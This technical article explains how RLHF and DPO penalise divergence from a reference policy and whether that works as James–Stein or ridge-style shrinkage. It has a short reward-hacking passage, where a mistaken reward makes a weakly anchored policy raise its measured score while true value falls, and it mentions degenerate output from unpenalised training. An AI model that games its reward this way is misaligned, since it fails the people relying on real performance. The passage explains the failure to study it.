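# Anchoring fine-tuned models to their pretrained distribution as a form of shrinkage

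## Fine-tuning with a reference policy

A reference policy is a frozen copy of a language model that developers use during fine-tuning to penalise departures from it. Fine-tuning adjusts an already fluent model toward answers that people prefer or that a program can check. The penalty is usually a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Penalising departures in this way closely resembles shrinkage, in which statisticians pull a noisy estimate toward a fixed value, accepting some bias in exchange for less variance.

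### From predicting text to earning rewards

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. For a fixed prompt $x$, the model therefore defines a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over all possible responses $y$. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring its actions, a policy is any rule for choosing actions. A language model is a policy whose action is the response.

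Developers first pretrain the model by adjusting its parameters until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The resulting model imitates both the good and the bad in that text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should know about the misconception, but nobody wants it to assert the misconception in half of its answers about the subject.

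Supervised fine-tuning narrows the pretrained model's distribution by continuing the same kind of training on examples of good behaviour. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The model from this stage usually serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

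Demonstrations are expensive, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. They are also poor at giving absolute marks: Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried numerical ratings early on and could not get consistent ones. So the next stage collects comparisons and fits a reward model to them, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number $r(x, y)$. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, under which the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

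$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards mean a coin flip, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Fitting consists of choosing $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, that is, minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over pairs with a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. Only differences matter here. Add the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt and all the predicted choices stay as they were.

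The reward model is an estimate, often made from noisy data. When Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the most positive of four story continuations, two labelers agreed 38% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. The researchers agreed with each other only about 62% of the time. A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained their labelers more closely for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Those labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, but they were choosing between two summaries, where random guessing gives 50%.

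In the last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts probability toward high-scoring responses. No human needs to read these responses. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and, for reinforcement learning, another 31,000, which had no human labels.

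Some tasks need no reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a variant in which a program checks each response and gives a fixed reward only if it is correct. Mathematics problems with known answers are the standard case. This removes disagreement among raters, but a checker that only matches final answers will also give full reward to a right answer reached by bad reasoning.

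### KL divergence and its two directions

The KL divergence from a distribution $P$ to a distribution $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose that on some yes-or-no question the reference policy answers yes half the time, and that after fine-tuning the policy answers yes 90% of the time. Then

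$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{reference}) = 0.9 \log\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37,$$

whereas swapping the two gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{reference} \,\|\, \text{policy}) = 0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51.$$

The two directions differ because each averages over a different distribution, and one can be infinite while the other is finite. If the policy always answers yes, the first divergence rises only to $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, but the second becomes infinite because the reference still gives half its probability to an answer to which the policy gives no probability. If instead the reference never answers no and the policy occasionally does, the first divergence is infinite and the second stays finite.

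RLHF normally uses KL(policy || reference), which the machine-learning literature calls the reverse KL. It heavily penalises responses that the reference would almost never give, but penalises the policy comparatively little for abandoning responses that the reference would give. For example, a policy that always gives one response $y$ has a divergence of only $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. This direction is also convenient, because trainers can estimate it from responses the policy is already generating, by comparing each response's log probability under the two models.

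Supervised fine-tuning uses the KL divergence in the other direction. Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that minimising the supervised loss is the same as minimising KL(data || policy), which forces the policy to spread its probability over everything that occurs in the data.

### The penalised objective and the tilted policy

Fine-tuning with a reference policy means maximising, on average over prompts,

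$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $\beta > 0$ is the penalty strength. In practice the trainer subtracts $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ from the reward of each sampled response and runs PPO on what remains.

This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Take one prompt and drop $x$ from the notation. Writing the KL divergence as an expectation and moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into

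$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it need not sum to one. Let $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$ be its sum, and define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The objective is then $-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its maximum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is the tilted policy $\pi^*$, which is the reference with each probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then renormalised.

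The formula is easiest to read as a statement about odds. For any two responses $a$ and $b$,

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} + \frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}.$$

The reference policy sets the initial odds between two responses, and the difference in their rewards shifts those odds, by more when $\beta$ is small. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, no finite reward can make the fine-tuned model produce it.

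For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy produces A much more often than B or C, and it produces C one time in twenty. The reward model scores C much higher than A or B.

| | Reward | Reference | Tilted, β = 5 | Tilted, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Response B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Response C | 3 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
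| Average reward | | 0.40 | 0.53 | 2.74 |
| KL from reference (nats) | | 0 | 0.01 | 2.37 |

The last column comes from multiplying the reference probabilities by $e^0 = 1$, $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and $e^6 \approx 403$, which gives 0.70, 1.85 and 20.2, and dividing by their sum, 22.7. The tilted policy is close to the reference when $\beta$ is large, but with the small $\beta$ the probability of C rises from 0.05 to about 0.89.

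As the last row suggests, another way to set the strength of the pull is to fix the divergence and adjust $\beta$ to match. Ziegler and colleagues did this because training runs with the same $\beta$ sometimes ended at quite different divergences. They chose a divergence budget, 10 nats for one of their tasks, and nudged $\beta$ up when the policy was over it and down when it was under.

The derivation assumes that the policy can take any form and that the optimiser finds the maximum, but real training falls short of this. In an experiment with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the tilted policy's reward by drawing many samples from the original model and reweighting them. After two million training samples, PPO was still clearly below that estimate, and longer training closed most of the gap. The tilted policy therefore describes where training is heading, and a model whose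 training stops early may be some way from it.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, runs the formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a language model. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. The probability of a human choice therefore depends only on the policy and the reference, so one can skip the reward model and fit the policy to the comparisons directly, by minimising

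$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\rho(y) = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the factor by which the policy has raised or lowered the reference's probability for $y$. This is the reward-model loss from before, with $\beta \log \rho$ standing in for the reward. Training needs no sampling from the policy, only a fixed set of labelled pairs.

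In this loss, $\beta$ controls the pull toward the reference, and there is no separate penalty term. With a smaller $\beta$, the policy must move further from the reference to account for the same preference. Suppose raters prefer one answer to another 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. To match that rate with $\beta = 1$, the policy must multiply the reference's odds between the two answers by $e \approx 2.7$. With $\beta = 0.1$, it must multiply them by $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

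With unlimited data and a correct preference model, DPO and penalised reinforcement learning target the same tilted policy. With limited data, they differ in which responses they use to compare the policy with the reference, and this matters for the comparison with shrinkage. The reinforcement learning penalty applies to whatever the policy currently generates, while the DPO loss uses only the responses in the dataset.

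### The original reasons for the penalty

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used the penalty in *Sequence Tutor*, before it was applied to chatbots. They pretrained a small recurrent network to predict the next note of a melody, then used reinforcement learning to teach it some rules of music theory. They kept a frozen copy of the pretrained network, which they called the prior policy. The idea came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying near a given policy. They wanted to keep what the network had learned from real melodies and to keep its output varied. They also did not trust their reward, since a handful of rules cannot capture what makes a tune good.

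Ziegler and colleagues applied the same penalty to a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, for similar reasons. The reward model had been trained only on ordinary text, so its scores meant little for very different text. Their raters also judged only the style of a continuation, so they used the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. The paper includes samples from a run without the penalty, in which the reward was a sentiment classifier trained on product reviews. Two continuations of the same story were the same string of junk, including the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

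A coding error in the same project showed the limits of this protection. It flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so training favored the worst-rated text while still keeping the model close to natural language. Overnight, the model learned to continue any prompt with sexually explicit text in fluent English.

Stiennon and colleagues, working on summaries with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, said the penalty served to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep it near text that the reward model had seen in training. The reasons given from 2016 to 2020 concerned models much weaker than current ones, and they do not all support the analogy with shrinkage equally well. Distrust of the reward far from its training data is a concern about estimation error, which statisticians share. The fluency argument is different because a reward for style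 alone omits coherence, however precisely style is measured, so the reference policy was supplying part of the goal.

Suppose the score of 3 for response C in the earlier example is a mistake and its true worth is 0. The weakly held policy, with $\beta = 0.5$, then has a true average of 0.08, well below the reference's 0.25. This is a small example of reward hacking, because the measured average rose from 0.40 to 2.74 while the true average fell. The strongly held policy, with $\beta = 5$, has a true average of 0.28. But if the score of 3 was correct, the strongly held policy misses most of the available improvement, averaging 0.53 compared with 2.74 for the weakly held one.

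Developers disagree about whether this protection is worth the tradeoff. According to Lambert's textbook, a KL penalty toward a reference policy is still the most common safeguard of its kind in RLHF as of 2026. But Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that many recent recipes for training reasoning models and tool-using agents leave it out. Is this penalty a form of shrinkage, and what does a model lose without it?

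## What a shrinkage estimator is and when it helps

Shrinkage comes from a simple estimation problem. There are $d$ unknown numbers, $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_d$, and one noisy measurement of each, $x_i = \theta_i + \text{noise}$. The noise averages zero, has variance $s^2$, and is independent from one measurement to the next. The unknowns might be the true batting averages of 18 baseball players, or the effects of a disease on thousands of genes. The obvious estimate of each number, the raw estimate, is its own measurement. A shrinkage estimator moves every measurement a fraction $c$ of the way toward a shrinkage target, $t_1, \dots, t_d$:

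$$\hat\theta_i = (1-c)\,x_i + c\,t_i.$$

With $c = 0$ this is the raw estimate, and with $c = 1$ it ignores the data.

### Bias, variance and the best amount of shrinkage

Statisticians usually judge such estimators by their risk, which is the total squared error, $\sum_i (\hat\theta_i - \theta_i)^2$, averaged over repeated samples. The raw estimate has risk $d s^2$, whatever the true values are.

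For the shrinkage estimator, the error in coordinate $i$ is

$$\hat\theta_i - \theta_i = (1-c)(x_i - \theta_i) + c\,(t_i - \theta_i).$$

The first part is the noise, scaled down. The second part is the same in every sample, because it depends only on how far the target is from the truth. When we square the sum and average over samples, the cross term vanishes because the noise averages zero. Adding up the coordinates gives

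$$\text{risk} = (1-c)^2\, d s^2 + c^2 D^2, \qquad D^2 = \sum_i (t_i - \theta_i)^2.$$

The first term is variance and the second is squared bias. As $c$ rises from zero, the variance starts to fall at once, while the squared bias grows only with the square of $c$. A small enough pull therefore always helps, even toward a bad target. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best fraction,

$$c^* = \frac{d s^2}{d s^2 + D^2},$$

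which is the share of the noise in the sum of noise and squared distance.

Take $d = 10$ and $s^2 = 1$, so that the raw risk is 10. If $D^2 = 10$, the best fraction $c^*$ is 0.5, which halves the risk to 5. If the target is worse, with $D^2 = 90$, the same $c = 0.5$ gives a risk of $2.5 + 22.5 = 25$, two and a half times the raw risk. The best fraction is now 0.1, which gives a risk of 9. A fixed $c$ beats the raw estimate exactly when it is less than $2c^*$, so $c = 0.5$ helps only when $D^2 < 30$.

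The difficulty is that $c^*$ depends on $D^2$, and so on the unknown numbers themselves.

### The James–Stein estimator

The measurements do contain some information about $D^2$. Let $S = \sum_i (x_i - t_i)^2$ be the squared distance from the target to the measurements. Its average is $D^2 + d s^2$, because noise tends to push the measurements further from the target than the true values are. The best fraction is therefore $d s^2$ divided by the average of $S$. The James–Stein estimator replaces that average with the observed value and uses a slightly smaller numerator:

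$$c = \frac{(d-2)\,s^2}{S}.$$

Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, proved that for three or more unknowns with normally distributed noise, some estimator has lower risk than the raw one whatever the true values are. Five years later James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave this explicit formula. For $d \geq 3$, its risk is below $d s^2$ for every set of true values and every fixed target. With one or two unknowns, any estimator that does better than the raw one for some true values does worse for others.

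A short proof in Bradley Efron's textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* makes it clear where the number three comes from. Take $s^2 = 1$. For any sufficiently smooth estimator, integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat\theta\|^2 - d + 2 \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \hat\theta_i}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Now let $c = b/S$ for some constant $b$. The first term on the right becomes $b^2\, \mathbb{E}[1/S]$, and the derivatives add up to $d - b(d-2)/S$. So

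$$\text{risk} = d - \big[2b(d-2) - b^2\big]\, \mathbb{E}[1/S].$$

The bracket is positive whenever $b$ lies between 0 and $2(d-2)$, and largest at $b = d-2$. When $d$ is 2, no positive $b$ makes the bracket positive. The unknown values affect only $\mathbb{E}[1/S]$, which is always positive, so they can change the size of the improvement but not its sign.

The next table gives the risk for ten unknowns with unit noise. The last column uses the exact risk formula of James and Stein.

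| Squared distance $D^2$ | Raw estimate | Fixed $c = 0.5$ | Best $c$ (needs the truth) | James–Stein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 6.2 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| 90 | 10 | 25 | 9 | 9.3 |

As the target gets worse, the James–Stein risk rises toward 10 without reaching it. A bad target therefore brings little benefit but does no harm on average, whereas with a fixed $c$ the harm has no upper limit. A good target still matters because most of the gain comes when $D^2$ is small relative to the noise.

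Statisticians call this result Stein's paradox. Efron (2023), in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator*, recalls that the formula looked implausible because the estimate of one number depended on independent measurements of the others. The ten unknowns could be entirely unrelated. The other measurements enter the formula only through $S$, where they help determine how far the target as a whole can be trusted. The theorem concerns only the total error, so it does not guarantee a smaller error for any one of the ten.

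The formula can be improved. When the measurements fall very close to the target, $c$ exceeds 1 and the estimate overshoots the target. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, note that capping $c$ at 1 lowers the risk for every set of true values. Maruyama and Takemura (2025), in *A new perspective on dominating the James–Stein estimator*, construct a class of estimators that beat the original. James and Stein knew that their estimator was not optimal, but they doubted that any estimator treating all directions alike would do appreciably better.

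The assumptions matter more in practice. James and Stein allowed for an unknown noise variance, if there is a separate estimate of it, and stated a weaker version of the theorem for non-normal noise. Real data often depart further from the assumptions. In A/B testing, where companies compare two versions of a product on many metrics at once, the metrics have unequal variances and may be correlated, so *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) treats the theorem as only an approximate guide.

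### Ridge regression and the problem of a fixed penalty

Most shrinkage in practice uses a penalty. Linear regression predicts an outcome from $p$ inputs, with an estimated weight $w_j$ for each. Ordinary least squares uses the weights that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors. If some inputs nearly duplicate each other, many combinations of weights fit almost equally well and the estimates become very noisy. Ridge regression adds a penalty of $\lambda \sum_j w_j^2$ to the sum of squared errors before minimising, which pulls the weights toward zero.

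If the inputs are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, the ridge solution is the least-squares solution divided by $1 + \lambda$. This is the shrinkage estimator from before, with a target of zero and $c = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so $\lambda = 1$ gives $c = 0.5$. With correlated inputs, the amount of shrinkage differs by direction. Ding's textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that ridge multiplies the least-squares estimate in each direction by $a_j/(a_j + \lambda)$, where $a_j$ measures how much the inputs vary in that direction. Ridge therefore barely changes well-measured combinations of weights and strongly shrinks poorly measured ones.

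Hoerl and Kennard proved in 1970 that there is always a positive penalty that gives a smaller average squared error in the weights than least squares, a result that *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) restates. This guarantee is much weaker than the James–Stein guarantee because no single penalty helps for every set of true weights. The range of penalties that help depends on the true weights and the noise variance, so an analyst who fixes $\lambda$ in advance may choose a value outside it. With $\lambda$ fixed, the squared bias grows without limit as the true weights move away from zero, as it does with $c = 0.5$ in the table.

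Analysts therefore usually choose $\lambda$ from the data. One early rule multiplies the estimated noise variance by the number of weights and divides by the sum of the squared least-squares weights. Like the James–Stein formula, this compares the noise with the observed distance from the target. But Ding warns that if the initial least-squares estimate is unreliable, a penalty computed from it is likely to be unreliable too. Cross-validation avoids computing the penalty from that estimate. In its simplest form, it leaves out one observation at a time, predicts it from the rest, and keeps the $\lambda$ with the smallest prediction errors.

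The target does not have to be zero. *Finite-Sample Risk Approximation and Risk-Consistent Tuning for Generalized Ridge Estimation* (2025) studies a ridge-type penalty toward a chosen value in nonlinear models. The earlier formulas are not exact for these models, but to a first approximation the error still splits into a variance that falls as the penalty grows and a squared bias that rises. The target can also come from a related problem with more data. Abba, Williams and Reich (2024) used such a target to fine-tune the last layer of a neural network in *A Bayesian shrinkage estimator for transfer learning*.

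### The empirical Bayes reading

There is another way to arrive at the James–Stein formula, which makes it look much less strange. Suppose that the unknown numbers themselves come from a normal distribution centred on the target, with variance $A$. This is a prior distribution: it describes where the numbers are likely to lie before anyone measures them. Bayes' rule combines it with the measurement, and the best estimate of $\theta_i$ is then

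$$t_i + \frac{A}{A + s^2}\,(x_i - t_i),$$

which is shrinkage with $c = s^2/(A + s^2)$. If the numbers are widely scattered around the target compared with the noise, $c$ is small.

A strict Bayesian has to specify $A$ beforehand, but an empirical Bayesian estimates it from the data, which is possible because there are many similar problems to learn from. Under this model each measurement has variance $A + s^2$ around its target, so we can estimate $A + s^2$ from the observed spread $S$. With unit noise, $(d-2)/S$ is an unbiased estimate of $1/(A+1)$, the Bayesian's $c$. Substituting this estimate for $c$ gives exactly the James–Stein estimator.

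Estimating $A$ from the data adds only a little risk compared with knowing it. For ten unknowns with $A = 1$ and unit noise, the raw estimate has a risk of 10. A Bayesian who knows $A$ achieves 5 on average, and James–Stein, which estimates $A$, achieves 6. But someone who guesses $A$ badly can do far worse than the raw estimate.

Efron and Morris used the method to predict the batting averages of 18 major league players for the rest of the 1970 season, after each had batted 45 times. As the target they used the mean of the 18 early averages, about .265. Because this target is estimated from the same data, $d - 3$ replaces $d - 2$ in the formula, and the guarantee needs at least four unknowns. Here $c$ came out to 0.79, so the method kept about a fifth of each player's distance from the mean.

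After a transformation that gave every early average a noise variance of about 1, the raw averages had a total squared error of 17.56, close to the 18 expected in theory for 18 unknowns. The shrunken averages had a total squared error of 5.01 and were closer to the later results for 15 of the 18 players. Early in a season, most of the spread between players' averages is luck, so pulling the averages together removes more error than it adds.

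The empirical Bayes view also makes it easier to shrink different measurements by different fractions. In a 2023 article, Efron compares the activity of 6,033 genes in prostate cancer patients and healthy controls. James–Stein multiplies every measured difference by 0.224, so a gene measured at 4, with a noise variance of 1, ends up at about 0.9. But most genes probably have no connection to the disease and a few have a strong one, and a normal prior doesn't describe that pattern. When Efron estimated a more flexible distribution from the same data, small differences shrank almost to zero, while the gene measured at 4 shrank only to about 2.6. Unlike James–Stein, the flexible approach doesn't guarantee lower total error than the unshrunk measurements whatever the true values are.

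### When single estimates get worse

Roberto Clemente, who hit .400 over the first 45 at-bats, was one of the three players whose prediction got worse. The method pulled his average down to .290, but he hit .346 for the rest of the season. His earlier seasons had shown that he was exceptional, but the formula treated all 18 players alike.

In a simulation in Efron's chapter, nine of ten true values lie between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth is 4. Over 1,000 simulated datasets, shrinking the estimates toward zero lowered the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13. It reduced the error for each of the nine values but nearly doubled it for the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04. According to Efron and Morris, shrinkage can in the worst case raise the risk for one coordinate to about $d/4$ times its risk without shrinkage, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. For 18 players, that is a factor of 4.5.

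Their remedy is to limit how far any estimate can move from its own measurement. In the baseball data, a limit of 0.68 standard deviations put Clemente's estimate at .351. It cut the worst possible risk for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52 and kept 80% of the savings. However, it also increased the largest actual error in the data, which was for Thurman Munson, who started at .178 and then hit .316.

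Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on what the estimates are for. A team manager choosing whom to sign cares about Clemente in particular, while someone forecasting the whole league can accept one bad prediction if many others improve. Efron says unshrunken estimates remain popular partly because they protect unusual individuals.

### Shrinking a probability distribution

The same idea works when the unknowns are probabilities. Suppose that $n$ observations fall into $p$ categories, and let $f_k$ be the observed frequency of category $k$. With few observations and many categories, most frequencies are very noisy, and categories that happen not to appear get a probability of zero. Hausser and Strimmer (2008), in *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator*, mix the frequencies with a target distribution $t$:

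$$\hat\theta_k = (1-c)\, f_k + c\, t_k.$$

They estimate the weight from the data as

$$c = \frac{1 - \sum_k f_k^2}{(n-1) \sum_k (t_k - f_k)^2},$$

and cap it at 1. The numerator divided by $n - 1$ estimates the total variance of the frequencies, and the remaining sum is their squared distance from the target. So this is again noise divided by observed distance, as in James–Stein.

Suppose ten observations fall into four categories with counts 6, 3, 1 and 0, and the target is the uniform distribution. The numerator is $1 - 0.46 = 0.54$ and the denominator is $9 \times 0.21 = 1.89$, so $c = 2/7$, or about 0.29.

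| Category | Count | Observed frequency | Target | Mixed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Adding one imaginary observation to each category and computing ordinary frequencies from the resulting 14 gives the same estimates. Hausser and Strimmer prove that, in general, mixing with weight $c$ is equivalent to adding $nc/(1-c)$ imaginary observations, distributed like the target. With 100 real observations in the same proportions, $c$ drops to about 0.03. With ten observations and a target of (0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05), the weight would be 2.4, which is capped at 1, so the estimate would be the target itself. The observed frequencies are so close to that target that noise alone could account for the difference.

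Many analysts add a fixed number of imaginary observations to each category, usually one or a half. Hausser and Strimmer compared this with their own rule, which chooses the shrinkage weight from the data, in simulations with 1,000 categories and between 10 and 10,000 observations. Adding a fixed number worked very well when the true probabilities were fairly even, and less well when they followed a power law, with a few common categories and a long tail of rare ones. When a handful of categories held nearly all the probability, it did badly, with larger errors than the raw frequencies. Hausser and Strimmer's rule had a small error in all four settings tested. This is good evidence for choosing the strength of shrinkage from the data, but simulations don't prove that it works for every distribution.

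### A checklist for claims of shrinkage

Many procedures pull one thing toward another, and not all of them reduce error for the reasons above. Anyone who claims that a procedure works as a shrinkage estimator should be able to identify five things.

1. **A raw estimate.** There has to be an answer that the procedure would give without the pull, and a true quantity which that answer estimates. Otherwise there is no error to reduce.
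2. **A target.** The gain depends on the target's distance from the truth relative to the noise. If the target comes from the same data as the raw estimate, the formula for the strength has to allow for that, as it does in the baseball example.
3. **A loss.** The James–Stein guarantee is for total squared error, and a different loss can call for a different strength. In one of Ding's simulations, the ridge penalty that was best for estimating the weights was the worst of the four candidates for predicting new outcomes.
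4. **A noise source.** Part of the raw error must change when someone collects the data again, because this is the part that shrinkage scales down. An error that recurs in every sample is a bias in the raw estimate, and the pull reduces it only if moving toward the target also happens to move toward the truth.
5. **A rule for the strength.** If the strength is fixed, there should be some reason to believe that it is less than twice the best value. If the data determine it, the rule needs either a theorem or a good record on data that played no part in the choice.

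## Whether a divergence penalty is a shrinkage estimator

How well a penalty meets the checklist's five conditions depends on whether one describes the fine-tuned model by its weights or by the probabilities it gives to responses. A penalty on changes in the weights is close to ridge regression and meets most of the conditions. A penalty on changes in the probabilities follows similar algebra, but much of the case for shrinkage relies on squared error, and developers want to raise expected reward, which does not behave like squared error.

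### Pulling weights toward their pretrained values

The weight version comes from image recognition. In 2018, people who fine-tuned an image classifier usually added weight decay, a ridge penalty that pulls every weight toward zero. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, argued that zero was a poor target for a network that started from useful pretrained weights. They penalised the distance from those weights instead:

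$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|w - w^0\|^2,$$

where $w$ is the vector of weights, $w^0$ is its pretrained value and $\alpha$ is the strength. The final layer was new for each task, so it kept ordinary weight decay. They called the method $L^2$-SP, for "starting point", and cited Stein's work as a precedent.

To see what the penalty does, let $w^*$ be the weights that minimise the training loss without it. Near $w^*$ the loss is roughly quadratic. Along each of a set of perpendicular directions it rises by $\tfrac12 \lambda_i (w_i - w_i^*)^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the loss in direction $i$. Adding the penalty and setting the derivative to zero gives $\lambda_i (w_i - w_i^*) + \alpha (w_i - w_i^0) = 0$, so

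$$w_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \alpha}\, w_i^* + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda_i + \alpha}\, w_i^0.$$

This is a shrinkage estimator with target $w^0$ and $c = \alpha/(\lambda_i + \alpha)$. With $\alpha = 1$, a direction with curvature 9 keeps 90% of its departure from the pretrained value, and one with curvature 0.1 keeps only 9%. Where the curvature is low, moving the weights along that direction hardly changes the training loss, so the data determine $w_i^*$ poorly. The penalty shrinks the departure most in these directions, as ridge regression does.

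The result is exact for linear regression. *Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets*, a 2020 paper on ridge regression with a nonzero target, explains the method as a correction that subtracts the target's predictions from the outcomes and then runs ordinary ridge regression on the residuals.

Li and colleagues tested their penalty on a network pretrained either on scenes, for the MIT Indoors task, or on ImageNet's object photographs, for the other tasks. They measured the network's accuracy on the new task and how many points it lost on its original task.

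| New task | Accuracy, weight decay | Accuracy, $L^2$-SP | Points lost on old task, weight decay | Points lost on old task, $L^2$-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Indoors 67 | 79.6% | 84.2% | 24.1 | 5.3 |
| Stanford Dogs 120 | 81.4% | 85.1% | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Caltech 256, 30 images per class | 81.5% | 83.5% | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Caltech 256, 60 images per class | 85.3% | 86.4% | 16.9 | 3.6 |

Both methods shrink, so the table compares two targets and does not show how either compares with no penalty. The pretrained target did better in every comparison. On Caltech 256 its advantage fell from 2.0 points to 1.1 when the number of training images doubled, which fits the shrinkage account, since a good target should matter less when there is less noise. But the evidence on noise is indirect. Li and colleagues repeated each experiment five times with the same training images, so the spread between runs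 reflects randomness in the optimiser and the new layer. Shrinkage reduces a different variance, which is how much the result would change with a fresh sample of images.

They also conceded that the idea of "true parameters" does not carry over readily to deep networks. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but leaves every prediction the same, so squared error has no single correct set of weights to be measured from. Accuracy on new images is a sensible loss, but the classical theorems do not cover it.

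Later work supports the weight-space reading in other settings. *DisTaC* (2025) multiplied the whole change in weights from fine-tuning by a factor between 0 and 3 on several vision tasks. A factor below 1 is shrinkage with the same $c$ in every direction. Over a broad range of these smaller factors, accuracy matched or exceeded that of the original fine-tuned model, while it was less robust to factors above 1. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves and Boursier, 2026) analysed a simple network that starts from pretrained weights and has no explicit penalty. When the pretrained weights have the right signs and no spurious entries, the network needs about as much data as a regression whose penalty explicitly favours the pretrained inputs.

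However, a single $c$ for all directions is often a poor choice. In *Ridge Regularization*, Hastie (2020) simulated a regression with 100 observations and 54 inputs, and James–Stein, which shrinks every direction equally, predicted much worse than a well-chosen ridge penalty.

### From divergence to a weighted ridge penalty

RLHF penalises the divergence between output distributions, but for small moves this amounts to a penalty on the weights. Suppose the reference has weights $w^0$ and the policy has weights $w^0 + \delta$. The KL divergence is zero at $\delta = 0$ and never negative, so its first derivative there is also zero. The leading term is therefore quadratic:

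$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{w^0+\delta} \,\|\, \pi_{w^0}) \approx \tfrac12\, \delta^\top F \delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)^\top\big].$$

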